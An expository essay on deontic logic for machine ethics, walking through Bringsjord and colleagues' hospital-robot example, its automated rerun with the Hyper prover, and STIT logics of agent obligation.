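# Formal ethical codes for robots: can the choice of code guarantee behaviour?

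## Ethical codes written as logic

Machine ethics studies how to build machines whose behaviour towards people is ethically acceptable. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. One question in the field is how anyone could know, before a robot starts work on a hospital ward, that it will follow the ethical code its overseers chose. An ethical code here is a set of rules under which some acts are obligatory, some permitted and some forbidden.

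In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic selected by humans. Such a logic has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. They set this proposal against the view, which they attribute to the computer scientist Bill Joy, that AI will inevitably produce robots that are both powerful and immoral. They also wanted overseers to have the reasons for a robot's conduct beforehand, in clear English, and to know that the code they affirmed is the one that constrains the robot.

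Logic was one approach among several. In 2005 AAAI, the American association for AI research, published the papers of a symposium on machine ethics. They included an earlier paper on mechanised deontic logic for robots, a design for a robot run on utilitarian principles, and a discussion of top-down and bottom-up models of human morality. The paper closest to the deontic logic one was *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), which proposes to mechanise Kant's ethics by having the machine test the maxim behind an act for consistency and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* presents connectionism as the alternative to deontic logic. In connectionism, a network of simple units learns from examples and holds no written rules.

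Bringsjord and colleagues give two conditions that their robots should provably meet:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

A robot that never moves would satisfy the first condition, provided the code does not forbid standing still. It would fail the second if the code obliged it to bring pain relief at six o'clock and it stayed at its charging station. Because of the proviso about ties and conflicts, the second condition does not determine what the robot will do when two duties conflict. A robot can meet both conditions under a brutal code as well as a humane one, so whether it behaves humanely depends on which code the overseers pick.

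### From a code in English to premises for a prover

The overseers begin by setting out the code in English. They may choose a form of utilitarianism, Kantianism or divine command theory, or blend theories. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine a hospital that doses painkillers on utilitarian grounds but treats mercy killing as a matter of strict duty. The researchers express no preference among ethical theories and say they want technology that supports whichever the overseers prefer. Besides general principles, a hospital code has to classify particular medical procedures as obligatory, permitted or forbidden in particular contexts, and people who know the ward have to supply those rules.

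Someone then has to translate the English into formulas. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics says that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The 2006 paper sketched this as: for every robot, every human and every state of affairs, if that state of affairs would injure the human, then the robot ought to see to it that it does not come about. Even this law needs variables for robots, people and states of affairs, plus an operator that ties an obligation to a particular agent. The paper justified the translation partly by saying that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not for the foreseeable future. That reason no longer holds, because language models can. The other reason, that a proof needs sentences with an exact form and an exact meaning, still holds.

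Besides the ethical code, the engineers give the machine a vocabulary, because a program can't use a rule about surgical patients without the concepts of surgery and patient. The paper mentions predicates such as "Medication" and "Patient". The engineers also write down general, non-ethical truths about the world. For example, "later than" is transitive, so if the injection came later than the blood test, and the blood test came later than admission, then the injection came later than admission. Finally, they add facts about the particular domain, such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works.

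All these formulas become premises for a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The authors guessed that there would be at most four million formulas, and thought that the reasoning programs of the day could already answer questions over that many fast enough. The prover works on the form of the formulas, so programmers give it the chosen logic's axioms and rules of inference but not the theory of what makes a formula true.

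Because humans are supposed to oversee the reasoning, Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, a style of proof close to the one mathematicians use on paper, in which one supposes something, derives a consequence, then discharges the supposition. Many fast provers instead use resolution, whose output is nearly unreadable to non-specialists. A prover that answers quickly may therefore give answers that a ward manager couldn't follow.

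Sometimes the prover will reach no verdict. The robot then suspends its behaviour while human overseers investigate, using an interactive system to put their own questions to the prover. This is a sensible default for a robot about to do something drastic, but less reassuring in intensive care, where a pause can itself do harm. Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, a later account of the same laboratory's work, describes a system in which every decision first goes through a very quick check in a simple logic, and slower, deeper reasoning starts only if the check reveals a need for it.

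### What a proof establishes

The rest of the argument depends on four terms, which one small example can explain. The first premise is that it is forbidden to give penicillin to any patient who is allergic to it. The second is that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin.

Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The two premises entail that giving penicillin to the patient in bed 4 is forbidden.

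A *proof* is a chain of steps from premises to conclusion, each allowed by a rule of the logic. The proof here has two steps. The first applies the general rule to bed 4, and the second combines the result with the fact about the allergy.

A *countermodel* is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which shows that the premises don't entail the conclusion. Without the second premise, a ward where the patient in bed 4 has no allergy and may have penicillin is a countermodel.

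A set of premises is *consistent* when all of them are true in at least one situation. If the premises imply that giving penicillin to the patient in bed 4 is forbidden, and a pharmacist adds that it is obligatory, the set becomes inconsistent in any logic where nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Entailment is defined in terms of truth and proof in terms of symbols, so what is provable could differ from what is entailed. A logic is sound if everything provable is also entailed, and complete if everything entailed is also provable. If the logic is sound, an overseer can rely on the prover's "yes". Soundness also means that a countermodel, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, shows that no proof exists.

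In classical logic, an inconsistent set of sentences entails every sentence, because no situation makes all its members true and so there can be no countermodel. A robot with inconsistent premises could prove any act permissible. Engineers therefore have to check a code for consistency before they trust any other answer, and contradictory codes need separate treatment.

The check for consistency can also test for entailment. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and use their prover, Hyper, to check whether the enlarged set is consistent. If it is not, the premises entail the conclusion. They test whether a rule in a code is redundant in the same way, by replacing it with its negation and checking for a contradiction. They first translate the deontic formulas into a description logic, a restricted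 language for which Hyper is a decision procedure, meaning that it always halts with a yes or a no. Full first-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", has no decision procedure, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. A prover for it may search forever when no proof exists, and a user cannot tell whether a long search will eventually find one.

Suppose nobody has recorded the allergy of the patient in bed 4. The prohibition no longer follows from the code, so a robot that avoids only what is provably forbidden would give the injection. The 2006 rule of Bringsjord and colleagues is stricter because it requires a proof that the act is permissible, and the missing record does not provide one. This protection depends on the code's permissive rules, however. If one of them permits penicillin for any patient with no allergy on file, the robot can prove that the injection is permissible,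 and the patient gets it.

Bringsjord and colleagues give three reasons for writing a robot's ethical code in logic instead of simply testing the robot. First, ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason over them logically, even in theories such as utilitarianism that also use numbers. Second, logic has served computer science well. The third and weightiest reason is trust. Bringsjord and colleagues see only two ways to establish that software deserves trust, though they do not rule out others. One is to run it on test cases, but this is inductive, so a robot may succeed on every trial and still fail on the next. The other is to look for a proof that it will behave as expected. If the premises of a valid proof are true, the conclusion must be true.

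The contrast is logically fair, but it favours proof less than it appears to. A ward trial tests the actual machine, including its sensors, motors and software bugs. A proof about formulas covers every situation in which its premises hold, even those no tester thought of, but no others. If an allergy record is filed under the wrong name, a premise is false, and even a flawless proof no longer guarantees the patient's safety. People usually check premises of that sort by looking and testing, so the proof's guarantee still depends on induction.

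### Standard deontic logic

The recipe leaves the choice of logic open. The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, or SDL, the simplest of the deontic logics. Its one new symbol is OB, and OB P reads "it ought to be that P". The other notions follow by definition. P is forbidden when OB not-P holds, and P is permitted when OB not-P does not hold. With "→" for "if ... then", the whole system consists of three kinds of axiom and two rules:

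- Every tautology of ordinary propositional logic is an axiom.
- OB(P → Q) → (OB P → OB Q). If it ought to be that a nurse who gives an injection records it, and it ought to be that the nurse gives the injection, then it ought to be that the nurse records it.
- OB P → not OB not-P. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- From P and P → Q, infer Q. Logicians call this rule modus ponens.
- If P is a theorem, so is OB P.

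The last rule applies only to theorems, so if the medicine is late, it does not follow that it ought to be late. Theorems are sentences that the logic proves without further premises, such as "the medicine is late or it is not". Calling that obligatory sounds odd, and Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 paper launched deontic logic as an active field, rejected the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), logicians generally regard the rule as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of logics, and few have defended it on its merits.

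OB is defined in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at the first world holds. OB P is true at a world when P is true in all of its ideal worlds. P is permitted when it is true in at least one of them, and forbidden when it is true in none. SDL requires only that every world have at least one ideal world, a condition called seriality.

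That demand makes the third axiom valid. Suppose OB P and OB not-P were both true at some world. By seriality, this world has an ideal world, where P and not-P would both have to be true, which is impossible. Without seriality, a world could lack ideal worlds, and then every sentence, even a contradiction, would be obligatory there because no ideal world would exist to make it false.

The ethical code, not SDL itself, determines which worlds are ideal. If a code orders a robot to switch off a patient's life support, the ideal worlds are those where the life support is off, and the logic works the same way.

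The axioms can also lead to a harmful conclusion when every premise from the ward is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* contains a puzzle that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967 about a guard who ought to know that the bank is being robbed. In a hospital version, a monitoring robot ought to know that a patient's heart has stopped. Whatever anyone knows is true, so "if the robot knows that the heart has stopped, the heart has stopped" is a theorem in any reasonable logic of knowledge. The rule for theorems then implies that it ought to be that if the robot knows this, the heart has stopped. The second axiom and modus ponens yield the conclusion that it ought to be that the patient's heart has stopped. The prover has made no mistake. Anyone who selects a deontic logic is therefore selecting some of the premises, and has to be as ready to defend them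 as the rules about medicines.

SDL also cannot represent agents or actions, which is a problem especially for robots. OB P means that P ought to be the case, but does not specify who should bring it about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a richer logic for their hospital robots.

Even with agents left out, SDL does not allow the inference from OB P to P. Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first modern attempt at a deontic logic, failed because it made what ought to be equivalent to what is the case. A countermodel with two worlds proves that SDL avoids this problem. Let P be "the patient gets pain relief on time". In the actual world the medicine is late, so P is false. In the second world the medicine arrives on time, so P is true. The second world is the only ideal world for both the actual world and itself. Every world therefore has an ideal world, which is all SDL requires. Since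 P is true in every world that is ideal relative to the actual one, OB P is true in the actual world, even though P is false there.

Adding the principle that obligations ought to be met, OB(OB P → P), would not guarantee that the robot does its duty. The principle is not a theorem of SDL, but it is already true in the countermodel, because everything obligatory happens in the ideal world. The medicine is still late in the actual world. Proving that the robot does its duty requires a separate premise that it does what it ought to do.

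## Four candidate codes for two hospital robots

Bringsjord and colleagues try out their method on an invented intensive care unit in 2020, where two robots work overnight. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and the drug for the pain is very expensive.

Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can switch off H1's life support without human authorisation, so that her organs go to five people who will die fairly soon without a transplant. The robots know about the five because the hospital's software agents manage the waiting lists and share the data. The researchers call this act "term". R2 can hold back H2's pain drug because the hospital is short of money, and they call this act "delay". They chose unpleasant acts because a scenario with only harmless ones would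 illustrate a safeguard poorly.

### The codes and the outcomes

Four codes are candidates for governing the ward. J is a very harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers R2, and O* extends its benevolence to R1. The four codes deal only with term and delay. With Ought(R, P) for "robot R ought to see to it that P", they come to this:

- J → Ought(R1, term)
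- J* → J, and J* → Ought(R2, delay)
- O → Ought(R2, not-delay)
- O* → O, and O* → Ought(R1, not-term)

The letter to the left of an arrow stands for a plain sentence, such as "code J is in force". The arrows run one way only. If O* is in force, R1 has a duty to keep the life support on, but R1 might have that duty even if O* is not in force.

The 2006 paper prints J* and O* without brackets, on a single line each. The line for O* is: O* → O and O* → Ought(R1, not-term). By the usual convention "and" binds more tightly than "if ... then", so the line would mean that if O* is in force, then if O and O* are both in force, R1 ought to keep the life support on. On that reading O* would not bring O into force, and by itself it would oblige neither robot to do anything. The English gloss beside the formula makes clear that it is meant as two separate conditionals, as in the list above.

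The gloss on J* contains a different mistake. It has R1 as the robot that ought to delay H2's drug, but the formula has R2. The formula must be right, because the researchers introduce J* as the code that extends J to the second robot.

Next come the outcomes. Two robots with two options each can leave the ward in four conditions, which the researchers label from best to worst:

| Outcome | What R1 does | What R2 does |
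|---|---|---|
| (+!!) | keeps life support on | delivers the drug on time |
| (-) | keeps life support on | delays the drug |
| (-!) | ends life support | delivers the drug on time |
| (-!!) | ends life support | delays the drug |

Each row corresponds to a formula. Does(R, P) means "R sees to it that P", so the first row becomes "if Does(R1, not-term) and Does(R2, not-delay), then (+!!)". Bringsjord and colleagues use plus and minus signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that anyone must measure outcomes in units of utility. They stipulate the ranking themselves, and no step of any proof compares two outcomes. In the formulas, (+!!) is a sentence with no inner structure, and the prover would work the same way if the label belonged to the bottom row.

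The last premise is the compliance assumption, that robots do what they ought to do. The 2006 paper states it for "stringent obligations", but the example needs it for every duty in the four codes.

### One yes and three noes

The overseers now suppose each code in turn and ask the prover whether (+!!) follows. Bringsjord and colleagues give the answers as no for J, no for O, no for J* and yes for O*. The proof behind the yes is short enough to do by hand:

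1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. Then O is in force too, by the first half of O*.
3. So Ought(R2, not-delay), by the rule for O.
4. Also Ought(R1, not-term), by the second half of O*.
5. By the compliance assumption, Does(R2, not-delay) and Does(R1, not-term).
6. So (+!!), by the formula for the best outcome.

The proof uses only one of the four outcome formulas and neither of the J rules. An overseer could delete the other three formulas and both J rules, and the answer would still be yes.

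Each of the three "no" answers needs a countermodel. The 2006 paper gives none, but they are easy to build with the models in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024), which covers the family of logics that the hospital formulas belong to. The worlds in such a model are the different ways the present moment can turn out. Each agent's options divide the worlds into groups, one for each option. An agent acts by picking a group, and the other agents' choices help settle which world in that group becomes actual. An agent sees to it that P if P is true in every world of the group it picks. At least one of an agent's options always counts as best, and the agent ought to see to it that P if P is true in every world of all its best options.

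Lyon and van Berkel illustrate this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who ride towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or keep right, so there are four possible worlds, and they collide in two of them. If traffic law obliges both to keep left and both obey, they don't collide. If it obliges only Jade, her obedience doesn't guarantee that they avoid a collision, because Kai can still keep right.

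The ward has the same structure, and its four worlds are the four rows of the table. R1 can keep the life support on, which allows (+!!) and (-), or end it, which allows (-!) and (-!!). R2 can deliver the drug on time, which allows (+!!) and (-!), or delay it, which allows (-) and (-!!).

If only code J is in force, R1's best option under J is to end life support. J does not cover R2, so both of R2's options count as best. Suppose R1 ends life support and R2 delivers the drug. R1 has then done its duty under J, R2 had no duty to break, and all the outcome formulas hold. The outcome is (-!), and (+!!) is false, so J does not entail (+!!).

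Under J*, both robots have duties. If they comply, R1 ends the life support and R2 delays the drug. This outcome is the bottom row, where (+!!) is false.

Code O obliges R2 to deliver the drug but contains no rule about R1, so R1 can end H1's life support without breaking the code. If both robots do these things, all the premises are true again and the outcome is (-!). H1 dies even though both robots have complied with a code that its designers regarded as common sense.

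If both robots comply, and each label applies only in its own row, the codes compare as follows:

| Code in force | Duties | Outcomes still open | Entails (+!!)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | (-!), (-!!) | no |
| J* | R1 ends life support, R2 delays the drug | (-!!) | no |
| O | R2 delivers the drug | (+!!), (-!) | no |
| O* | R2 delivers the drug, R1 keeps life support on | (+!!) | yes |

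J* guarantees the worst outcome as firmly as O* guarantees the best. O guarantees that H2 gets pain relief, which has some value to H2, and rules out the worst outcome. A single query about (+!!) doesn't distinguish J, J* and O, because the answer is the same for all three.

The slip in the gloss on J* is a single wrong digit, but it would become serious if an engineer copied it into the formula. J* would then oblige R1 to see to it that H2's drug is late. R1 cannot guarantee a delay, because R2 could still deliver on time whichever option R1 takes. In Lyon and van Berkel's logic, an agent ought to see to something only if it can, and no agent's choice can stop another agent from exercising an option. If the engineer had also recorded that R2 is able to deliver the drug on time, J* would contradict the other premises. Contradictory premises entail every sentence, so the prover could then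 derive (+!!) from J*, and the cruellest of the four codes would pass the test.

### Whether only O* allows the best outcome

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude from their four answers that the technique will settle on O*, "because only in that case can the outcome (+!!) be obtained". The answers show that O* guarantees (+!!), the best outcome, and that the other three codes don't guarantee it. They don't show that the best outcome requires O*. That claim has a different logical form, (+!!) → O*, and none of the four queries tests it.

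It is also false on the ward as described. If O is in force without O*, R1 has no duty concerning the life support, but it may happen to leave the machine running, perhaps because nothing that night prompts it to do anything else. If R2 also delivers the drug, the outcome is (+!!), although O* is not in force. The best outcome can also occur by accident when none of the four codes is in force. O does not entail (+!!) in the sense that O does not guarantee it, but the outcome may still occur.

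A standing order from H1's doctor might also oblige R1 to keep the life support on, so R1's restraint need not be accidental. Together with O and the compliance assumption, the order entails (+!!) even though O* is not in force. The guarantee requires both duties. O* is one way to impose them, and the only one among the four candidate codes.

The stronger claim is nearly right for J and J*. If J is in force and R1 complies, it ends H1's life support, and nobody would then describe the ward by the top row of the table. But the premises do not imply that (+!!) is false. The formula for the best outcome makes the robots' good conduct sufficient for (+!!) but not necessary, so the premises allow (+!!) to be true even if R1 ends the life support. An engineer who wants to prove that J excludes the best outcome has to add the converse premise that (+!!) holds only if R1 keeps the life support on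 and R2 delivers the drug on time. With that premise, J and J* each entail that (+!!) is false, but O still entails neither (+!!) nor its negation.

This suggests using the prover to check two things about each code: whether it entails the best outcome, and whether it entails that the best outcome does not occur. With the converse added, O entails neither, while J and J* entail only the second. An overseer who has only the first result can't tell a code that lacks a rule from one that orders a killing. Adding one rule for R1 repairs O and gives O*, but no additional rule would repair J as long as it keeps its own rule.

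Bringsjord and colleagues also write that under O* "neither robot can perform a misdeed". That is true of the two acts in the example, if the robots comply with the code. But O* has no rule against giving H1 the wrong injection, and the same proof would still be valid if R1 gave her one. Also, only one code is in force in each of the four queries, and no premise prevents someone from activating two at once.

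### The Athena encoding

Bringsjord and colleagues report that they had already implemented and demonstrated the example. They refer to the work on mechanised deontic logic from the 2005 symposium, in which Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello used Athena, an interactive system for writing and machine-checking proofs. According to Lyon and van Berkel, this work encoded a natural deduction system for the logic in Athena so that proofs could be formally verified, but it did not specify a search procedure that is sure to stop, and it offered no explanation when a search for a proof failed.

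To establish the yes, someone writes down the six steps for O*, and the machine confirms that each follows by a rule. The three noes need more than a proof checker, because rejecting a proposed proof shows only that this proof is bad, and an unfinished search doesn't show that no proof exists. Bringsjord and colleagues recognise that a no requires a countermodel, and they recommend a separate program for finding one. Lyon and van Berkel's procedure, published nearly two decades after the Athena work, always halts for this kind of logic and returns either a proof or a countermodel. For code O, it could return a situation like the one above in which H1 dies, and a ward manager could see from it which rule was missing.

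The 2006 paper sketches a way for readers without Athena to check the example with any ordinary first-order prover. "Ought" and "not" become functions that build names of formulas, and a predicate T marks the named formula as a theorem. The rule that O* obliges R1 to keep the life support on becomes O-star ==> T(o(r1,n(term))). The printed version lacks the last bracket, so typing it in as printed should cause a syntax error. The other rules must be translated the same way, and the paper calls the resulting proofs easy if the obligations are assumed to be stringent.

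Even so, Bringsjord (2006) states in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides on the same example, that people have to help with the reasoning "because machines are such dim reasoners".

### The rerun in standard deontic logic

Eight years later, Furbach and colleagues ran the four codes through Hyper, an automatic prover, with no human guidance during the proof. To do this, they translated the example into standard deontic logic, citing a claim in the literature that the richer logic of the 2006 paper is not essentially different. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) describes the run again more briefly.

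SDL's obligation operator doesn't take an agent, so the robot is named in the formula that follows the operator. Ought(R1, not-term) becomes OB not-act(R1, term), which reads "it ought to be that R1 does not end life support". The outcome formulas also change slightly. In SDL, R1 either ends life support or does not, so the four rows cover every case. In the 2006 version, Does(R1, term) and Does(R1, not-term) can both be false, for instance if R1's choice leaves open whether the machine keeps running. None of the four formulas then applies.

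The codes now have consequences only for ideal worlds, so the outcome formulas have to hold there too. Furbach and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each formula with OB in front. The copy for the best outcome is OB(if R1 does not end life support and R2 does not delay the drug, then (+!!)).

Does O* guarantee the best outcome? To find out, Furbach and colleagues check whether a set of sentences is satisfiable, which is another word for consistent. The set contains:

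- the rules for the four codes and the outcome formulas, in both copies;
- the sentence that O* is in force;
- the sentence that not-(+!!) is permitted.

One can verify by hand that the set is unsatisfiable, which means that O* leaves no permitted way for the best outcome to fail. Permission for not-(+!!) requires an ideal world in which (+!!) is false. Because O* is in force, R1 does not end life support in that world, and because O* brings O into force, R2 does not delay the drug there. The OB copy of the formula for the best outcome then makes (+!!) true there as well, which is a contradiction. Without the OB copy there would be no contradiction, since (+!!) could be false in an ideal world even if both robots behaved well.

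With O in place of O*, the set is satisfiable. A world in which R2 delivers the drug and R1 ends life support can be ideal under O, and (+!!) can be false in that world. J and J* fail in a similar way, and Hyper confirmed that none of the three suffices. Furbach and colleagues conclude that "(only)" O* leads to the most desirable behaviour, and the "only" is true in the sense that no other code passes the test.

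The test proves OB (+!!), that the best outcome ought to be the case. Both papers phrase the question as whether the outcome "will come to pass", but the SDL version includes no assumption that obligations are met, so the conclusion applies only to the ideal worlds.

### From a formula to the prover

Furbach and colleagues translate the codes into a description logic called ALC, which describes classes of things and relations between things. Here the things are worlds. The class O* contains the worlds in which code O* is in force, and a relation r links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it.

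Take the rule O* → OB not-act(R1, term). "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the rule becomes: not O*, or OB not-act(R1, term). The OB turns into "for every world that r leads to", written ∀r, and "or" turns into the union of two classes, written ⊔. The result is

¬O* ⊔ ∀r.¬act(R1, term)

This is the class of worlds that either lie outside O* or whose ideal worlds are all ones in which R1 leaves the life support on. Seriality becomes an axiom about all worlds. A named world, *a*, stands for the actual ward. Furbach and colleagues place *a* in the class for each premise, in O*, and in the class of worlds that r links to at least one world where (+!!) does not hold.

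A second translation produces clauses, which are implications of the form "if all these conditions hold, then at least one of these alternatives holds". For the rule above, the clause amounts to "if O* is in force at x, y is ideal relative to x, and R1 ends life support at y, then there is a contradiction". The translation takes polynomial time and avoids exponential growth in the number of formulas. Hyper then tries to build a situation that satisfies all the clauses, branching wherever a clause has more than one alternative. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such situation exists.

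Putting OB before the outcome formulas makes them hold in worlds one step from *a*. That is enough here because no code in the example places one obligation inside another. For codes that do, Furbach and colleagues offer a second version, which gives the same answers. It treats the outcome formulas as general axioms, like seriality, so they hold in every world, however many steps away.

The yes answer for O* is meaningful only if the premises with O* in force, but without the permission, are satisfiable, since contradictory premises would also guarantee (-!!). A model with one world shows that they are. The world is ideal relative to itself, the life support is running, the drug is on time, O and O* are in force, J and J* are not, and (+!!) is true. Every premise holds in this world.

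Furbach and colleagues demonstrate their consistency check on a different example, a puzzle about whether someone who steals ought to be punished. They write the puzzle in SDL in three ways. Hyper finds the first version inconsistent. The second is consistent, but the independence check shows that one of its rules follows from another.

The independence check also works on the hospital codes. If we replace the rule that O obliges R2 to deliver the drug on time with its negation, that O is in force and R2 is permitted to delay, the new set is satisfiable, so the rule does not follow from the others. O* also depends on this rule. Without it, R2 could delay the drug in an ideal world under O*, and the guarantee of (+!!) would be lost even though the wording of O* had not changed.

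Hyper took 0.048 seconds to show that the set of clauses for O* is unsatisfiable, or 2.596 seconds including the translation from description logic into clauses. Pellet, a program designed for description logics, took 2.548 seconds on the same problem. When the outcome formulas were general axioms, the totals fell to 2.102 seconds for Hyper and 2.468 for Pellet. Furbach and colleagues call the two programs comparable and leave a wider comparison to future work. Translation took nearly all of Hyper's time, and an engineer could translate a code once and store the result. But the problem has only about a dozen formulas, far too few to show how either program would cope with the four million that Bringsjord and colleagues allow for a real domain.

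## A logic of what an agent ought to bring about

"It ought to be that H2 gets pain relief" does not assign a task to either hospital robot. The sentence may be true whether the drug is in R1's tray, R2's tray or a locked pharmacy. Even when the formula names a robot, as in the SDL rerun of the hospital codes, the operator OB still describes only what is true in ideal worlds.

Ideal worlds are a poor guide for an agent that controls only part of the outcome. Suppose a robot can give a patient a standard drug, with a result worth 5, or an experimental drug, with a result worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the ideal worlds are those with the highest value, the robot gives the experimental drug and the drug works in all of them, so it ought to be that the robot gives the experimental drug. But the robot can choose only which drug to give, so it can't guarantee the result worth 10.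 The philosopher John Horty used a gambling example with the same structure in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* to distinguish what ought to be from what an agent ought to do.

### Choices as sets of possible futures

Horty built his logic on STIT ("seeing to it that"), which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed. The countermodels for the hospital codes already used STIT's idea that an agent acts by picking a group of worlds. In full STIT, time branches, and the groups contain histories, which are complete courses of events still possible at a given moment.

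For questions about a single moment, the plain worlds of those countermodels are enough. Does(R, P) means, as before, that P is true throughout the group R picks. Two more operators describe the moment as a whole:

- Settled P is true if P is true at every world of the moment, so P holds whatever anyone chooses.
- Possible P is true if P is true in at least one world of the moment.

The "Does" operator is usually called Chellas's STIT, after Brian Chellas. It has the odd consequence that if it is settled that today is Tuesday, every robot sees to it that today is Tuesday, because that is true in whichever group the robot picks. A stricter operator, the deliberative STIT, adds the condition that P is not settled. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) points out that each operator can be defined from the other using Settled,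 so an engineer can write a code with either.

Independence of agents is the rule that no agent can stop another from exercising an option. Every combination of options, one for each agent, must have at least one world in common. So if R1 has an option that guarantees the lamp is on, R2 can't have one that guarantees it is off. But real robots can block each other. If a doorway is wide enough for only one robot, "R1 goes through now" and "R2 goes through now" can't both be options. The engineer has to describe the options as attempts, such as "R1 heads for the door", and let the worlds differ in who gets through.

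Independence also limits what one agent can make another do. Suppose R1 sees to it that R2 sees to it that P, and take any world *v* of the moment. By independence, some world *u* lies both in the group R1 has picked and in the group of R2's that contains *v*. At *u*, R2 sees to it that P, so P is true throughout R2's group, including at *v*. Since *v* could be any world, P is settled. R1 can therefore bring about R2's act only in the empty sense that P is true whatever either robot does. Balbiani and colleagues use this fact to shorten the logic by treating "Settled P" as an abbreviation of Does(R1, Does(R2, P)) when there are two or more agents. A model of one moment leaves out how a robot supervises another over time, by acting first and so changing the options the other has later.

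### The dominance ought

To define what an agent ought to do, Horty assigns each history a numerical value that is the same for all agents. His rule, the dominance ought, compares an agent's options while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

Suppose a robot can bring a patient a tablet, an injection or nothing. At the same moment a nurse decides whether to stay with the patient. The injection works better than the tablet, but someone needs to watch for side effects. The values are:

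| Robot's option | Nurse stays | Nurse leaves |
|---|---|---|
| tablet | 6 | 4 |
| injection | 9 | 2 |
| nothing | 5 | 1 |

The calculation runs as follows:

1. List what the other agents might do. Here the nurse's two options give the two columns.
2. Compare the robot's options within each column. One option weakly dominates another if, in every column, each of its possible results is at least as good as each possible result of the other.
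3. Look for strict dominance, where one option weakly dominates another but not the reverse. The tablet strictly dominates nothing (6 against 5, and 4 against 1), and so does the injection (9 against 5, and 2 against 1). Between tablet and injection there is no dominance, since the injection is better if the nurse stays and the tablet is better if she leaves.
4. Keep the options that no other option strictly dominates. These are the tablet and the injection.
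5. The robot ought to see to it that P if all the remaining options guarantee P.

Both remaining options guarantee that the patient gets a painkiller, so the robot ought to see to that. It has no duty to bring the tablet in particular, and none to bring the injection.

The rule compares values only within a column, so it doesn't matter that bringing nothing while the nurse stays is worth 5 and bringing the tablet while she leaves is worth 4. Within a column, only the order of the values matters, so raising the 9 to 900 would change nothing. Raising the 2 to 4 would give the robot a duty to bring the injection, which would then be as good as the tablet if the nurse leaves and better if she stays.

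Step 2 refers to "each possible result" because chance may leave several results open even after everyone has chosen. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives an example in which one action leads to a result worth 3, another to one worth 8, and a third to one worth either 7 or 9. The first action is eliminated, but the second and third both remain because a guaranteed 8 is better than 7 and worse than 9. Likewise, the robot with the experimental drug has no duty either way, because 5 lies between 0 and 10.

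That answer is cautious and uses none of the robot's knowledge of probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the nurse stays. The expected value of the tablet is then 4 + 2*p* and that of the injection is 2 + 7*p*, so the injection is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. At 90 per cent, the injection's expected value is 8.3 and the tablet's is 5.8, yet the dominance ought still permits both options. Any rule that never picks a strictly dominated option keeps the duties that follow from dominance and may add others.

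Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add such a rule to the logic, along with operators for knowledge and belief. Their motivating case, also set in a hospital, involves an anaesthetic that is deadly unless the patient has had an empty stomach for at least eight hours. Nurses enter the wrong time for the last meal, the anaesthetist trusts the chart, and the patient dies. She ought to have withheld the drug if we judge by the values of the actual histories, but ought to have given it if we judge by what she justifiably believed. A prover that uses the plain dominance ought will derive the duty to withhold the drug if its premises include the true mealtime, but a robot on the ward may have only the chart.

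### Best options without numbers

Lyon and van Berkel's models, which were also used for the hospital codes, mark at least one of each agent's options as best instead of using numbers. The worlds in those options are the agent's best worlds. Their model of the drug example would drop the six values and mark the rows for tablet and injection as best.

The two researchers had already shown that one can convert Horty's models into equivalent models of this simpler kind. The conversion makes proofs easier to automate. It also moves part of the ethical work outside the prover, because someone has to decide which rows are best before the prover starts, whether by comparing values, consulting the law or following doctor's orders.

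The simpler models yield a short proof of a famous principle, that ought implies can. Suppose R ought to see to it that P.

1. At least one of R's options is best.
2. Since R ought to see to it that P, P is true in all of R's best worlds, and so throughout that option.
3. If R takes that option, R sees to it that P. So Possible Does(R, P) is true.

The principle protects a robot from impossible demands, but it can also produce contradictions. Suppose someone locks the pharmacy and the system records that R2 can't deliver H2's drug. If the code still contains an unconditional duty for R2 to deliver it, the premises contradict each other, and the prover can derive any conclusion, including ones about R1. The locked door should only excuse R2 from this one duty, so the engineers have to make the duty depend on R2's being able to deliver the drug.

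In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2021), van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten versions of the principle, based on different meanings of "can". The weakest require only that a duty be free of contradiction, or that someone or something could make P true. A lunar eclipse meets both conditions, although no robot can bring one about. The version used in the proof above, which they call ability, requires that the agent have an option that guarantees P.

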